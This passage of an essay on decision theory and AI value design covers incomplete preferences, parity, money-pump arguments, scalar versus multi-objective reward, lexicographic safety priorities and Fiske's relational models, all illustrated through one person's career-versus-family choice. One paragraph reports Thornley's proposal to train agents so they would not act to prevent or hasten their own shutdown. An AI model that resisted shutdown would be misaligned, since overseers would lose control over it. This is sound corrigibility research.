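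These statements seem too strong. Cost-benefit analysis needs a price for each visit before it can add anything up, but the scale in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem comes from preferences between gambles. If Mara could rank every gamble involving salaries and visits, and her rankings satisfied the axioms, she would have a utility function without measuring money and family in a common unit. Even if its numbers didn't measure how valuable her options are, they would still represent her preferences. A preferential gap is a more serious problem, because no single utility function can represent preferences that contain one.

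### The small-improvement argument

Mara's hesitation doesn't show that she has a gap, since people also hesitate between options they like equally. Philosophers separate the two cases with the small-improvement argument, which Chang named. In Raz's version, a person chooses between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, decision theorists were already discussing a version for preferences in the 1950s.

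In Mara's case, "the job" means the new job with a visit every second week, and "staying" means her present job with a visit every week. The "improved job" is the new job with an extra £500 a year. The argument runs as follows:

1. Neither the job nor staying is better than the other.
2. The improved job is better than the job.
3. The improved job is not better than staying.
4. If the job and staying were equally good, anything better than the job would also be better than staying.
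5. So the job and staying are not equally good, and by the first premise neither is better.

The second premise is hard to dispute, since the two jobs differ only in pay. The fourth follows from the meaning of "equally good". If Mara were choosing between identical posts at two branches of the same firm, an extra £500 at one branch would be enough to decide between them. Most of the disagreement is about the first and third premises. They are based on how the choice looks to Mara, and she could be wrong about it.

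### Four explanations of the same answers

The new job could pay any of a series of salaries, each £500 higher than the last. Staying is clearly better at the lowest salaries, and taking the job is clearly better at the highest. In the range between, Mara can't say that either is better, and £500 more or less doesn't change that. Philosophers offer at least four explanations of this range.

On one account, there is an exact salary at which the job becomes better than staying, but Mara doesn't know what it is. The extra £500 leaves her undecided because it is small compared with her uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, replies with Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. Wang thinks the choice would stay hard even if the student could predict exactly what he would contribute to the war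 and how his mother would fare, so ignorance of the consequences isn't the whole difficulty. But a defender of the ignorance account can say that the student still doesn't know how the consequences compare, and that he wouldn't learn this from perfect predictions. Wang describes this account as a minority position.

John Broome argues that "better than" is vague. Some people are clearly bald, some clearly aren't, and for others it is neither true nor false that they are bald, however carefully we count their hairs. Likewise, for salaries in the middle range, it is neither true nor false that the job is better than staying. Broome also argues that this vagueness rules out salaries at which it is simply false that either option is better. If there were a range of such salaries, it would hardly end at an exact pound, so near the top there should be salaries at which it is false that staying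 is better but indeterminate whether the job is. But Broome holds that if it is false that one option is better and not false that the other is, then the other is better. The job would therefore be better at those salaries, which contradicts the claim that this was indeterminate.

Broome's principle is controversial, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several counterexamples to it. Without the principle, vagueness is still a possible explanation, but so is real incomparability with vague boundaries. *The small improvement argument (2008)* concludes that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness.

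Raz accepts that, in the middle range, neither the job nor staying is better and the two are not equally good. He takes this to mean that they can't be compared, though Mara may have good reasons for either and may reasonably choose either.

Chang agrees with Raz that none of the three usual relations holds, but denies that comparison has failed. She thinks there is a fourth relation, which she calls "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are so different that "equally creative" seems wrong too. To show that they are still comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo. Each is slightly less creative than the one before, and the last is plainly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. Chang argues that a small difference in one respect can't turn a comparable pair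 into an incomparable one, so every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo, is comparable with Mozart.

In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that this argument is a sorites, the puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. If "comparable with" is vague, many small steps can take us from clear comparability to clear incomparability even though no single step does so. If the term is precise, Elson argues, the argument either assumes what it should prove or fails to persuade anyone who doubts it. Elson's objection seems right, so parity remains a possible view, but the argument for it is weak.

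Parity matters to Chang mainly because she holds that a choice between options is justified only if they can be compared. A choice between incomparable careers would then fall outside the scope of reason. Others hold that a choice is justified as long as no available option is better. By this weaker standard, Mara may take the job or stay even if the two are incomparable, so it matters less whether we call them "on a par".

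These accounts are mostly about which option is better, not whether Mara prefers one. If one life would be better but she doesn't know which, she may still have no preference between them. Some philosophers argue that the grammar of comparatives guarantees that one of any two things is at least as good as the other. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that Mara has a preference.

### A set of utility functions

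Wlodek Rabinowicz observes that options which can't be ordered by assigning each a single number may still have a more complex numerical representation. Economists have worked out such a representation for preferences. In 1962 Robert Aumann, who thought completeness the most questionable of the axioms, studied what remains of expected utility theory without it. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a fuller result. If a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, but not necessarily completeness, they can be represented by a set of utility functions. One lottery is at least as good as another for her if and only if every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second. If some functions rank one lottery higher and some the other, her preferences don't rank the two.

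To see how this works, score Mara's options from 0 to 10 for prosperity and for family. If w is the weight on prosperity, the utility of an option is

u(option) = w × prosperity + (1 − w) × family

Suppose she rejects any weight below 0.4 or above 0.6 but finds no weight in between more correct than the others. Each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 gives one function in her set.

| Option | Prosperity | Family | Utility at w = 0.4 | Utility at w = 0.5 | Utility at w = 0.6 |
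|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 8 | 3 | 5.00 | 5.50 | 6.00 |
| Improved job | 8.1 | 3 | 5.04 | 5.55 | 6.06 |
| Staying | 4 | 7 | 5.80 | 5.50 | 5.20 |

The improved job beats the original job at every weight, so she prefers it. At w = 0.4 staying beats both jobs, and at w = 0.6 both jobs beat staying, so she has no preference between staying and either job. These are her answers in the small-improvement argument. Only the two extreme weights need checking, because an option that scores higher at both also scores higher at every weight between them.

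A large enough improvement in the offer would settle the question. The new job beats staying at every weight if its prosperity score exceeds 10, and loses at every weight if the score falls below about 6.7. If each £500 changes the score by 0.1, the salary offer would have to rise by more than £10,000 for Mara to prefer the job, or fall by more than about £6,700 for her to prefer staying. Although her preferences are incomplete, an assistant could still use them to reject low offers on her behalf and estimate how much to ask for in a negotiation.

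With a narrower range of weights, there would be fewer pairs of options she could not rank, and with a single weight there would be none. If the range included every weight from 0 to 1, she would prefer one option to another only if it was at least as good for both prosperity and family and better for one of them.

Giving each option a range of numbers works less well than using a set of functions. In Joshua Gert's version, one item is better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, argues that this model violates basic axioms of comparison. It also gives the wrong answer in Mara's case. Her job ranges from 5.00 to 6.00 and the improved job from 5.04 to 6.06. Because the ranges overlap, the improved job isn't better on Gert's rule, although it is the same job with more money. The set of functions avoids this because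 each function compares the two jobs at the same weight. Gert's ranges lose that weight-by-weight comparison, as does an error bar around a single reward score.

The set also gives a definite ranking in some risky choices that look puzzling. In a problem adapted from the philosopher Caspar Hare, a coin toss will decide where Mara lives, and she can choose between two arrangements. Under the first, she gets the improved job if the coin lands heads and stays with an extra £500 a year if it lands tails. Under the second, she stays as she is on heads and gets the plain job on tails. She has no preference between the improved job and staying as she is, or between staying with £500 more and the plain job, so however the coin lands, she won't prefer the first arrangement's result to the second's. Yet the first gives her the same chances of moving and staying, with £500 added either way. It has the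 higher expected utility at every weight (5.44 against 5.40 at w = 0.4, and 5.66 against 5.60 at w = 0.6), so the set ranks it higher. Hare also argues for taking the extra money.

Aumann showed that, under suitable conditions, there is a single function that agrees with every preference a person has, but it also ranks pairs that she doesn't. With w = 0.5, for example, the improved job correctly scores higher than the original job, but it also scores 0.05 higher than staying. An assistant that maximised this function would tell Mara to move, while with w = 0.45 it would tell her to stay. Both functions fit all her preferences, so the advice depends on which one the designers happened to use.

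Whether this is a mistake depends on why Mara is undecided. If there is a correct weight and she doesn't know it, the assistant should treat the range as uncertainty. If it considers all weights from 0.4 to 0.6 equally likely, the average is 0.5, and it should recommend the improved job unless it can easily find out more. If no weight is correct, there is nothing to average, and the 0.05 is meaningless. So designers who treat every undecided user as uncertain about her own utility function have taken a side in the philosophical dispute. They can't determine from Mara's choices alone whether they are right. As Wang points out, someone who picks one of two options may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference while deliberating.

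The other accounts fit the set of functions about equally well. For Broome, each weight can be one way of making the vague word "better" precise. On an analysis of parity that Rabinowicz has developed, two options are on a par when it is reasonable to prefer either, so each weight can stand for a reasonable preference. An engineer can use the set without deciding between these interpretations.

### The money pump for completeness

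The usual defence of completeness is that gaps in preferences can cost a person money. Suppose Mara has accepted the improved job. Her present employer then offers to keep her on. She has no preference between the improved job and staying, so she may accept. Next, the new employer repeats its original offer, without the extra £500. She has no preference between that and staying, so she may accept again. She is now £500 a year worse off than when she began, although she never chose anything she thought worse than what she had. In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, she would then pay a small fee to return to the improved job, and the swaps could start again.

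This can't happen to someone whose preferences are complete and transitive. If she is willing to make both swaps, she considers staying at least as good as the improved job, and the job at least as good as staying. She must then consider the job at least as good as the improved job, so she hasn't lost anything by her own standards.

This money pump is weaker than the one with the three flats, where Mara preferred every swap. Here her preferences only permit the swaps, and she can keep the improved job without going against them. A defender of completeness can answer that rational preferences shouldn't even permit a series of choices that is certain to leave her worse off. That demand is reasonable, but she can meet it while still leaving some options unranked.

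Elliott Thornley argues in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that such a person can follow the rule of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Mara can give up the improved job to stay, but she must then refuse the plain job, because she turned down a better version of it. If she follows this rule, she never completes the pump. She has to remember the options she has declined, so an assistant acting for her would need to record them, as it needed to record her promise to her father. If she could see all the offers in advance, she could simply compare whole plans and reject the one that ends with the plain job.

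Johan Gustafsson defends the argument for completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He assumes that what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on the options still available. When Mara chooses between staying and the plain job, the improved job is no longer available. On this view, it doesn't matter that she declined it, and accepting the plain job is still reasonable if it was reasonable before.

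The principle is stronger than needed to explain why wasting money is irrational, though it has some appeal because people often cling to past decisions for bad reasons. Thornley's rule has a clear purpose, and following it doesn't require Mara to go against her own preferences, because she had no preference between staying and the plain job. Broome suggests another reason why the past can matter. By choosing to stay over the improved job, Mara has in effect also decided against any worse version of the job. She can change her mind later, but she should then disown her earlier decision, and Broome doesn't think it is always irrational to end up worse off by doing so. He does find it puzzling when someone endorses both decisions at once.

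Other replies depend on what the person is choosing. Having a career requires staying with it for some time, so the reasons for choosing one are also reasons against constant switching. Choosing can also change what a person cares about. Chang thinks that when the reasons found in the options don't settle a choice, a person can create a new reason by committing to one of them. After Mara commits to the life near her father, the plain job may no longer tempt her. These replies are plausible for careers and friendships but less so for a choice between two equally tempting holidays, where Thornley's rule still works.

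Critics can say, with some truth, that anyone following the rule ends up acting as if her preferences were complete. Once Mara has turned down the improved job, she acts as if she preferred staying to the plain job. But if she had first turned down staying with a raise in favour of the plain job, the rule would have forbidden her to go back to staying without the raise. No single ranking of the options themselves predicts both refusals. A utility function over whole histories could, but only if those histories included what she had declined.

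### What philosophers conclude for AI

Wang quotes Chang as writing in *Human in the Loop!* (2024) that "current technological design makes no room for hard choices". Chang favours having a person make these choices, and her view of commitment gives a reason for this besides the risk that the machine will make mistakes. If Mara partly decides who she will be when she chooses between the job and staying, an assistant that chose for her would partly decide that for her, even if she had no objection to the option it chose.

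Wang criticises Chang for not specifying which technologies the complaint covers and tries to supply the missing argument. Systems that pursue several objectives usually combine them into a weighted sum, so any two options are either ranked or tied. Some systems instead list every option that can't be improved on one objective without a loss on another. This leaves too much undecided, because the list could include both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake. Neither method distinguishes a gap in the ranking from a tie. Wang concludes that AI agents designed as optimisers can't recognise a hard choice. Wang explores, but doesn't test, a remedy that in effect uses a set of utility functions. An agent has several reward models with slightly different weights and treats a choice as hard when the models rank the options differently.

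The conclusion holds for a system that applies one weighted sum directly to Mara's options. It is less convincing for an assistant based on a language model, because a reward model can score answers rather than the options themselves. It can give its highest score to the answer that neither option is clearly better and the choice is hers. The assistant would then maximise one number while correctly reporting the gap in her ranking. Wang doubts that language models really make choices, and thinks that accurate data on which choices people find incommensurable would be hard to collect, because few people can reliably tell a gap from indifference or uncertainty. The data problem seems the more serious objection, but it also applies to Wang's own remedy, which requires finding out which weights belong in the set.

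The legal scholar Allan McCay argues in *Apples and Oranges* (2025) that incommensurability may make alignment harder and may slow the automation of work such as law, where decisions set justice against efficiency. In his view, a system that can't rationally resolve such conflicts would be "super-ish" rather than truly superintelligent. He suggests that developers build models that recognise when a choice involves incommensurable values, and devise something like a Turing test for how models handle such choices.

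McCay's proposal about recognition is sound, but his claim about intelligence needs more support. Lawyers often rank options that bear on different values, as Chang's comparison of the state and the traffic warden shows, so a model may be able to learn many of those rankings too. Failing to rank options is a defect, in a machine or a person, only if a ranking exists. Inventing a ranking where there is none is also a defect. A test of the kind McCay wants should therefore include easy choices between very different values as well as hard ones, so that a model can't pass by classifying every choice as incommensurable.

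Thornley sees a use for gaps in the AI system's own preferences. He has proposed training agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, even when either alternative becomes slightly better, so that they won't accept even a small loss to prevent or hasten a shutdown. Indifference would not be enough, since an indifferent agent would come to prefer whichever alternative was slightly improved. The proposal depends on the reply to the money pump argument, because if agents with gaps were bound to waste resources, training for competence would tend to remove the gaps.

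Wang also raises the problem of how a system should resolve a hard choice once it has recognised one. People can sometimes form a preference they didn't have before by reconsidering what they want. Wang knows of no technology that lets an AI agent revise its objectives in a similar way, and doubts that we should want one, since the agent might change them for the worse. If the assistant doesn't resolve the choice itself, it can ask Mara or pick at random. Picking at random is fine for two similar trains, but it should ask her about the job, and she may well need more time than the employer's deadline allows.

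## Weighted sums, thresholds and strict priorities

The scores for Mara's two jobs came from a weighted sum of prosperity and family. Designers of AI systems often combine values this way, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't require it. Someone who can rank every option may follow a rule that no weights reproduce, such as never letting either part of her life go badly, or always putting one value first. Only some of these rules can be represented by a utility function.

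### The dispute over scalar reward

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising a reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. Their reward is a scalar, a single number at each step, rather than a vector, which keeps several numbers separate. In their example, a system that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, invent tools, persuade people to help and eventually set up a company. They say that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that people can supply the reward when they can't define a goal but can recognise it. They see little need for special methods for several objectives, because a general solution to maximising reward also solves the special cases.

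In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that this reverses the general and special cases. A single reward is a list of length one, so a method that works for lists of any length also works for a single reward, but a method built for a single reward may not work for longer lists. They add that the pebble collector looks much like the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a very capable system uses up all the world's resources to make paperclips.

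The pebble collector might well be intelligent, but its reward represents nobody's values. Silver and colleagues could therefore be right about intelligence even if a scalar reward can't adequately represent values. The argument about generality doesn't settle much either. If designers could restate every problem with several rewards as a problem with one, using several would only be a different notation. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that Richard Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, told them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

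The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. In the method Vamplew and colleagues prefer, the system learns a separate total for each objective, and a utility function combines the totals into one number when the system has to choose. They mainly object to designers combining the objectives before the system starts learning.

Their biological evidence is much less persuasive than their mathematical argument about weighted sums. They point out that food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one, and they take the brain's changing exchange rate between the two as evidence against a single objective. But a single score that takes hunger and thirst as inputs can change in the same way, just as a reward for visiting Mara's father can depend on whether she promised to go.

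### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose Mara can devote her life to her career, devote it to her family, or split it between them. As before, w is the weight on prosperity.

| Option | Prosperity | Family | Sum at w = 0.3 | Sum at w = 0.5 | Sum at w = 0.7 | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All career | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| All family | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Split | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

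The split scores 4 whatever the weights are. One of the two weights is always at least a half, so one of the extreme options always scores at least 5, and the split never wins. The split is still a sensible choice, and neither of the other options beats it on both values. On a graph of the two scores, it lies below the straight line joining the extremes, and no weights can give a point there the highest weighted sum. If the split were worth 6 on each value, it would lie above the line, and equal weights would give it the highest score.

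Even when suitable weights exist, they can be hard to find, because a small change in the weights can produce a large change in behaviour. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report that, on some problems in their work on avoiding side effects, a system with a single reward was much harder and slower to tune for safe behaviour than one with several.

Mara can choose the split using a single number, as the last column of the table shows. The rule "maximise the smaller value" gives each option one score, and the split has the highest. Even a sum works if each value has diminishing returns. Adding the square roots of the two scores gives about 3.2 for each extreme and 4 for the split. So the best reply for Silver and colleagues is that a single number can represent more than "weighted combinations" suggests. A reward learned from human judgements need not be a weighted sum, since a neural network can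 fit far more complicated formulas.

The smaller-value rule requires more of the scores than a weighted sum does. Adding 2 to every family score never changes which option has the highest weighted sum, but it can change which has the highest smaller value. Suppose two options have prosperity and family scores of (3, 9) and (5, 2). Their smaller values are 3 and 2, so the first option wins. Adding 2 to the family scores gives (3, 11) and (5, 4), whose smaller values are 3 and 4, so the second wins. To use this rule, the assistant has to know when Mara's family life is going as badly as her career, not only how much of one she would give up for a bit more of the other. Anyone who doubts that the two values share a unit should find this comparison harder to accept than a pair of weights.

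### Outcomes or averages

Mara could also toss a coin to choose between all career and all family. If she applies the rule to each outcome, the smaller value is 0 either way, so the toss is worth 0 and the split is still better. If she instead applies the rule to the averages, which are 5 for prosperity and 5 for family, the toss is worth 5 and beats the split.

Researchers call the first method's score the expected scalarised return and the second's the scalarised expected return. Only the first is an expected utility, because the second violates the independence axiom. Under the second method, all career and all family both score 0, so independence requires them still to tie after she mixes each evenly with all family. But mixing all career with all family gives the coin toss, which scores 5, while mixing all family with itself still scores 0.

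If Mara makes the choice only once, averages seem like the wrong measure, because she will end up with either no family life or no career, and the average describes neither future. Averages seem more sensible when the choice is repeated. Suppose she faces it on 50 weekends, and what matters is the smaller of her two totals for the year. If she splits every weekend, she gets 200 of each. If she tosses a coin every weekend, the smaller total averages about 222, and if she alternates, she gets 250 of each. We don't need a rule about averages to get this result, because the outcome is now the whole year.

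People also sometimes seem to care about the chances themselves. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin than choose which child gets it, even though one child goes without either way. She can still have a utility function if the outcomes include whether the child who missed out had a fair chance. Including this seems as reasonable as including regret in Allais's lotteries.

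Skalse and Abate consider rules that rank a system's policies by the average total of each of several rewards. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does. This is because a 50–50 mixture of two policies has an expected reward halfway between theirs, and a formula based on the averages behaves that way only if it is a weighted sum. They compare the result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, with Mara's values here taking the place of the members of a group. Under certain conditions, Harsanyi's theorem requires the group's utility to be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

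If the rule applies to outcomes, a single reward can work, but the better choice each weekend depends on which total is behind. So, as with Mara's savings, the description of the situation must include both running totals. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley add that the designers would have to hold back the reward until the final totals are known, and that such rare rewards make learning slow.

The designers can shorten the wait by rewarding each weekend for the change it makes to the score. If Mara spends the first weekend at work, she earns nothing, because her family total is still 0. If she then spends the second with her father, she earns 10. The system still needs the running totals, though, so Vamplew and colleagues can fairly ask why it shouldn't learn directly from those totals.

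### Strict priority

Suppose Mara's assistant also orders her father's prescriptions. She wants it to minimise the chance of a dangerous mix-up, and to consider price and delivery only when pharmacies are equally safe. This is called a lexicographic order because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter counts only when the first letters match. The assistant would choose a pharmacy with a one-in-a-million chance of a mix-up over one with a two-in-a-million chance, however slow and expensive the safer pharmacy is.

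In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner described preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not necessarily continuity. Each outcome gets a list of numbers instead of just one. To compare two lotteries, we calculate the expected value of each number in the list. The lottery with the higher first expected value is better, and the second matters only if the first are exactly equal. If continuity also holds, a single number per outcome is enough.

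Hausner's theorem doesn't give the length of the list. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, describe a condition under which it has exactly two numbers. Their "Safety First" axiom assumes an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. If preferences among the safe lotteries satisfy continuity, then

u(safe outcome) = (0, its ordinary utility)

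u(unsafe outcome) = (−1, 0)

The expected value of the first number is the negative of the probability of the unsafe outcome. In a simple planning example, the best plan from one starting point gives up a high reward for a safer route. From another starting point, where both routes are equally dangerous, the best plan takes the route with more reward.

We can see where continuity fails by trying to score Mara's present job as we did before, with a gamble between the new job and the worst outcome. If the worst outcome is now a mix-up with her father's medicine, she refuses the gamble at a 99% chance of the new job, and even at 99.9999%. She accepts only at 100%. Since no probability makes her indifferent between the gamble and staying, we can't use this method to score staying.

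No formula for a single score can represent a strict priority for safety over speed if the probability of safety can take any value from 0 to 1. At each probability, fast delivery would have to score higher than slow delivery, leaving a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different probabilities couldn't overlap, because every option with a higher probability of safety would have to score above every option with a lower one. Each gap would contain a fraction, so each probability would need a fraction of its own. This is impossible because there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

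The obvious objection to strict priority is that even a tiny reduction in risk outweighs any gain. Mara's assistant would send her on a six-hour drive to another pharmacy to lower the chance of a mix-up by one in a billion. Since two options almost never carry exactly the same risk, price and delivery would hardly ever affect the choice. The assistant can only estimate the risks, so errors in its estimates would often determine which option it picks. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where people can't trade the objectives off, and that these cases may be less common in practice.

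One remedy is to ignore small differences in the first value, but this can make preferences intransitive. Suppose Mara ignores differences in risk of up to one in a million. Pharmacy B's risk is 0.6 in a million higher than A's, and B is a little cheaper. C's risk is 0.6 in a million higher than B's, and C is cheaper still. She prefers B to A and C to B because of price. But C's risk is 1.2 in a million higher than A's, so she prefers A to C.

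A defender of the single number can answer better by giving safety a very large weight. Suppose the assistant chooses from a fixed list of pharmacies, any two unequal risks of a mix-up differ by at least one in a million, and price and delivery together are worth between 0 and 10 points. With a penalty of 11 million points for a mix-up, even the smallest difference in risk lowers the riskier pharmacy's expected score by 11 points, which is more than price and delivery can make up. The assistant then makes exactly the choices that strict priority requires. The same method works for any finite list of options, provided the weight is large enough.

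No weight is large enough for every possible lottery. If a new pharmacy's risk is only one in 100 million higher than another's, the penalty for the difference is 0.11, and a modest discount outweighs it. This also explains why the answer is consistent with Skalse and Abate's finding that, except in trivial cases, no Markov reward reproduces a lexicographic ranking of all policies. A single reward may make the right policy come out best and still fail to rank all the others correctly, because a system can mix its policies in any proportion and so has infinitely many to rank. Shakerinava and colleagues note that a scalar may suffice for a specific task in a known, fixed environment.

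So the assistant can't learn from Mara's choices that her priority is strict, because any finite record of choices that fits strict priority also fits a large enough weight. The two will still give different advice about some risk she hasn't faced yet. If she would accept an extra one-in-a-billion risk to avoid the six-hour drive, the large weight describes her better, even if she says that nothing matters more than her father's safety. What people mean when they say they would never trade a value is partly a question for psychology.

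### Limits on an average

Mara may only want to keep a risk or a cost within a limit, rather than make it as small as possible. Reinforcement learning researchers usually write this as a constrained problem, in which a system maximises the average total of one reward while keeping the average total of another above a threshold.

Suppose the first value is how much Mara enjoys a month and the second is how much she saves, in thousands of pounds. A month at home is worth (1, 0), a month abroad (5, −1) and a month of overtime (0, 3). She maximises enjoyment, provided that her savings don't fall on average. She then prefers the month at home to the month abroad, because the month abroad would reduce her savings.

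Now mix each of them evenly with the month of overtime:

home or overtime = (0.5, 1.5)

abroad or overtime = (2.5, 1)

Both mixtures stay within the limit, and the second is more enjoyable, so Mara's preference reverses. Independence forbids this. Bowling and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that constrained problems fall outside their definition of a goal. They also show that continuity fails. If a trip worth (5, 0) became available, Mara would prefer it to the month at home, and the month at home to the month abroad. But any gamble between the two trips that includes even a small chance of the more expensive one breaks the limit, so no gamble between them is exactly as good as staying at home.

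Her best plan is a gamble with a 75% chance of the month abroad and a 25% chance of overtime, which gives an average enjoyment of 3.75 and average savings of exactly 0. No weighted sum ranks this plan above all others. With a weight of 1 on enjoyment and 1.25 on savings, the month abroad and the month of overtime both score 3.75, and so does every mixture of them, even though choosing the month abroad for certain breaks the limit. With any other weight on savings, one of the two scores higher than any mixture. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that constrained problems may require random choices in this way, and that the best policy may depend on where the system starts. By contrast, under mild conditions a lexicographic problem has a policy without random choices that is best from every starting point.

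Whether the gamble is sensible depends, again, on whether Mara takes it once or repeatedly. Over four months, she can go abroad for three and work overtime for one, and the overtime pays for the trips. If she draws lots for a single month, she will probably go abroad and lose £1,000, with no overtime pay to cover the loss. A limit on the average is even less suitable for a serious harm, because it lets a chance of doing better than the limit make up for a chance of doing worse.

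She could apply the limit to each outcome instead. If breaking it subtracts a fixed number of points, say 6, the rule is an ordinary utility function with a drop at the threshold. If no gain can justify any chance of breaking it, the rule is a form of "Safety First" and needs two numbers.

### More numbers or a better formula

Whether a rule fits a utility function therefore depends on what it applies to as well as on its formula.

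| Rule | Does it fit a utility function? | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller value of each outcome | Yes | A formula other than a weighted sum, and running totals if the values build up over time |
| Limit on each outcome, with a fixed penalty | Yes | A formula with a drop at the threshold |
| Strict priority among finitely many known options | Yes, for choosing among them | A large enough weight |
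| Strict priority over all lotteries | No, because continuity fails | Two or more numbers for each outcome |
| Smaller value of the averages, or a limit on an average | No, because independence fails | Separate averages, which it combines at the end |

The last two rows fail for different reasons. Hausner's lists of numbers still satisfy independence, so giving each outcome a longer list can't represent a rule that violates it. Such a rule can still give every lottery a single score, such as the smaller of its average prosperity and average family scores. But the system can't compute that score by averaging one number per outcome, so it has to keep prosperity and family separate until it knows both averages. For these rules, Vamplew and colleagues are right that designers shouldn't combine the rewards in advance.

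Strict priority over all lotteries is the only rule in the table that no single score can represent, even one that applies to whole lotteries. It is probably also more demanding than most people's actual priorities. None of these rules involves a preferential gap, since even someone with strict priorities has a definite answer for every pair of options. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* uses Aumann's work on incomplete preferences to extend a theorem much like that of Shakerinava and colleagues to people who can't compare some options.

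## Four modes in which people judge social relations

When Mara says that nothing matters more than her father's safety, she may mean that she would never trade it for anything. She may also mean that she doesn't think about her father in terms of trades at all. The anthropologist Alan Fiske (1992) argues in *The Four Elementary Forms of Sociality* that people use four mental models to organise and judge most of their dealings with each other, and that only one of these uses prices and rates. The evidence for the models is fairly good, but even if Fiske is right, a single score for Mara's values wouldn't necessarily force that one model onto the rest of her life.

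### The four models

Fiske's account, known as relational models theory, grew out of his fieldwork in a village in Burkina Faso. The models themselves are familiar:

- In communal sharing, people treat everyone in a group as equivalent for some purpose. Guests at a party drink from the same punch bowl, and nobody counts the glasses.
- In authority ranking, they place people in an order, as an army does. Those above can expect deference, and those below can expect protection.
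- In equality matching, they keep things even. Members of a car pool take turns driving and know who owes whom a ride.
- In market pricing, they attend to ratios and rates, such as an hourly wage or a partner's percentage share in a business.

Market pricing doesn't have to involve money. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Models Theory* gives the example of a judge who sets a punishment in proportion to the crime. The four models don't cover dealings in which someone ignores other people or merely uses them.

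People usually combine the models. Fiske describes a formal dinner at which the hosts buy the food and pay the servants (market pricing), invite people who have previously invited them (equality matching), seat the guests by rank (authority ranking) and let everyone help themselves (communal sharing).

Mara could think about her promise to visit her father in any of the four modes, and what would excuse a missed visit depends on which one she uses.

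| Model | How Mara sees the promise | What would excuse a missed visit |
|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | He is family, and family look after each other | Someone else in the family needs her more that day |
| Authority ranking | He is her father, and he asked her to come | He gives her permission to stay away |
| Equality matching | He looked after her for years, and now it is her turn | She makes an extra visit the following week |
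| Market pricing | The visit takes a day and does them both some good | The day is worth much more to her spent elsewhere |

An assistant with data only on how often Mara keeps her promise can't predict which of these excuses she would accept. Booking an extra visit would solve the problem under equality matching but not under authority ranking, where she needs her father's permission. Offering to send him £50 instead may well offend him.

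Equality matching also requires a record of past visits, because a single Sunday doesn't show whether she is behind. This is only the familiar problem of a reward that doesn't depend on history, and the assistant can solve it by counting the visits.

### The match with types of scale

Fiske noticed that the four models resemble the four types of scale in Stevens's classification. Communal sharing resembles a nominal scale. For a given purpose, each person either belongs to the group or doesn't. If Mara shares a household with her brother and he shares it with a cousin, then she shares it with the cousin too. Authority ranking resembles an ordinal scale. One of any two people ranks higher than the other, but how much higher is undefined.

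In equality matching, people can add and subtract, so differences are meaningful, as on an interval scale, but the starting point of the count doesn't matter. Fiske points out that you owe me one dinner invitation whether we have just met and I invited you once, or I am one ahead in an exchange that began 30 years ago. In market pricing, people can also multiply and divide, which requires a ratio scale with a real zero, such as a price of zero.

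The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between the last two models with two cases in which everyone gets the same extra amount. If every candidate in a debate gets five more minutes to speak, the debate is still balanced, but if every convict gets five more years in prison, the punishments are no longer proportionate. Sentences of one year and ten years, for example, become six and fifteen, so the more serious crime now carries 2.5 times the punishment instead of ten times.

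Market pricing also differs from the last section's strict priorities in that, within one market, enough of a cheap thing is worth more than any single expensive thing. In Fiske's example, some number of kola nuts is worth more than any horse. If Mara wouldn't accept any amount of convenience in return for even the smallest risk to her father, she isn't using market pricing for that choice.

The match is only approximate. Owing nothing is a real zero, and owing four rides is twice as much as owing two, so a debt of rides fits a ratio scale. The interval scale fits the running total of rides each person has given, and the debt is the difference between two such totals. Fiske doesn't try to prove that people's relationships have these exact structures, because precise enough data hardly ever exist. Instead, he offers a qualitative survey of many cultures and areas of life.

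### Wrong names and sorted acquaintances

Experiments provide evidence that people at least sort their relationships into these four types. By 1992, Fiske had counted 19 studies, which used seven methods to test six predictions in five cultures.

Seven of the studies examined everyday mistakes in which people called a familiar person by the wrong name, misremembered whom they had been with, or did something to or for the wrong person. If the models shape everyday thinking, people should tend to confuse two acquaintances with whom they have the same type of relationship. Fiske and his colleagues found this tendency in all seven studies. People also confused acquaintances of the same sex, the same race or a similar age, but the effect of the relationship remained after the researchers allowed for these similarities. Fiske later found the same pattern among Bengali, Chinese, Korean and Vai participants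 (the Vai live in Liberia and Sierra Leone).

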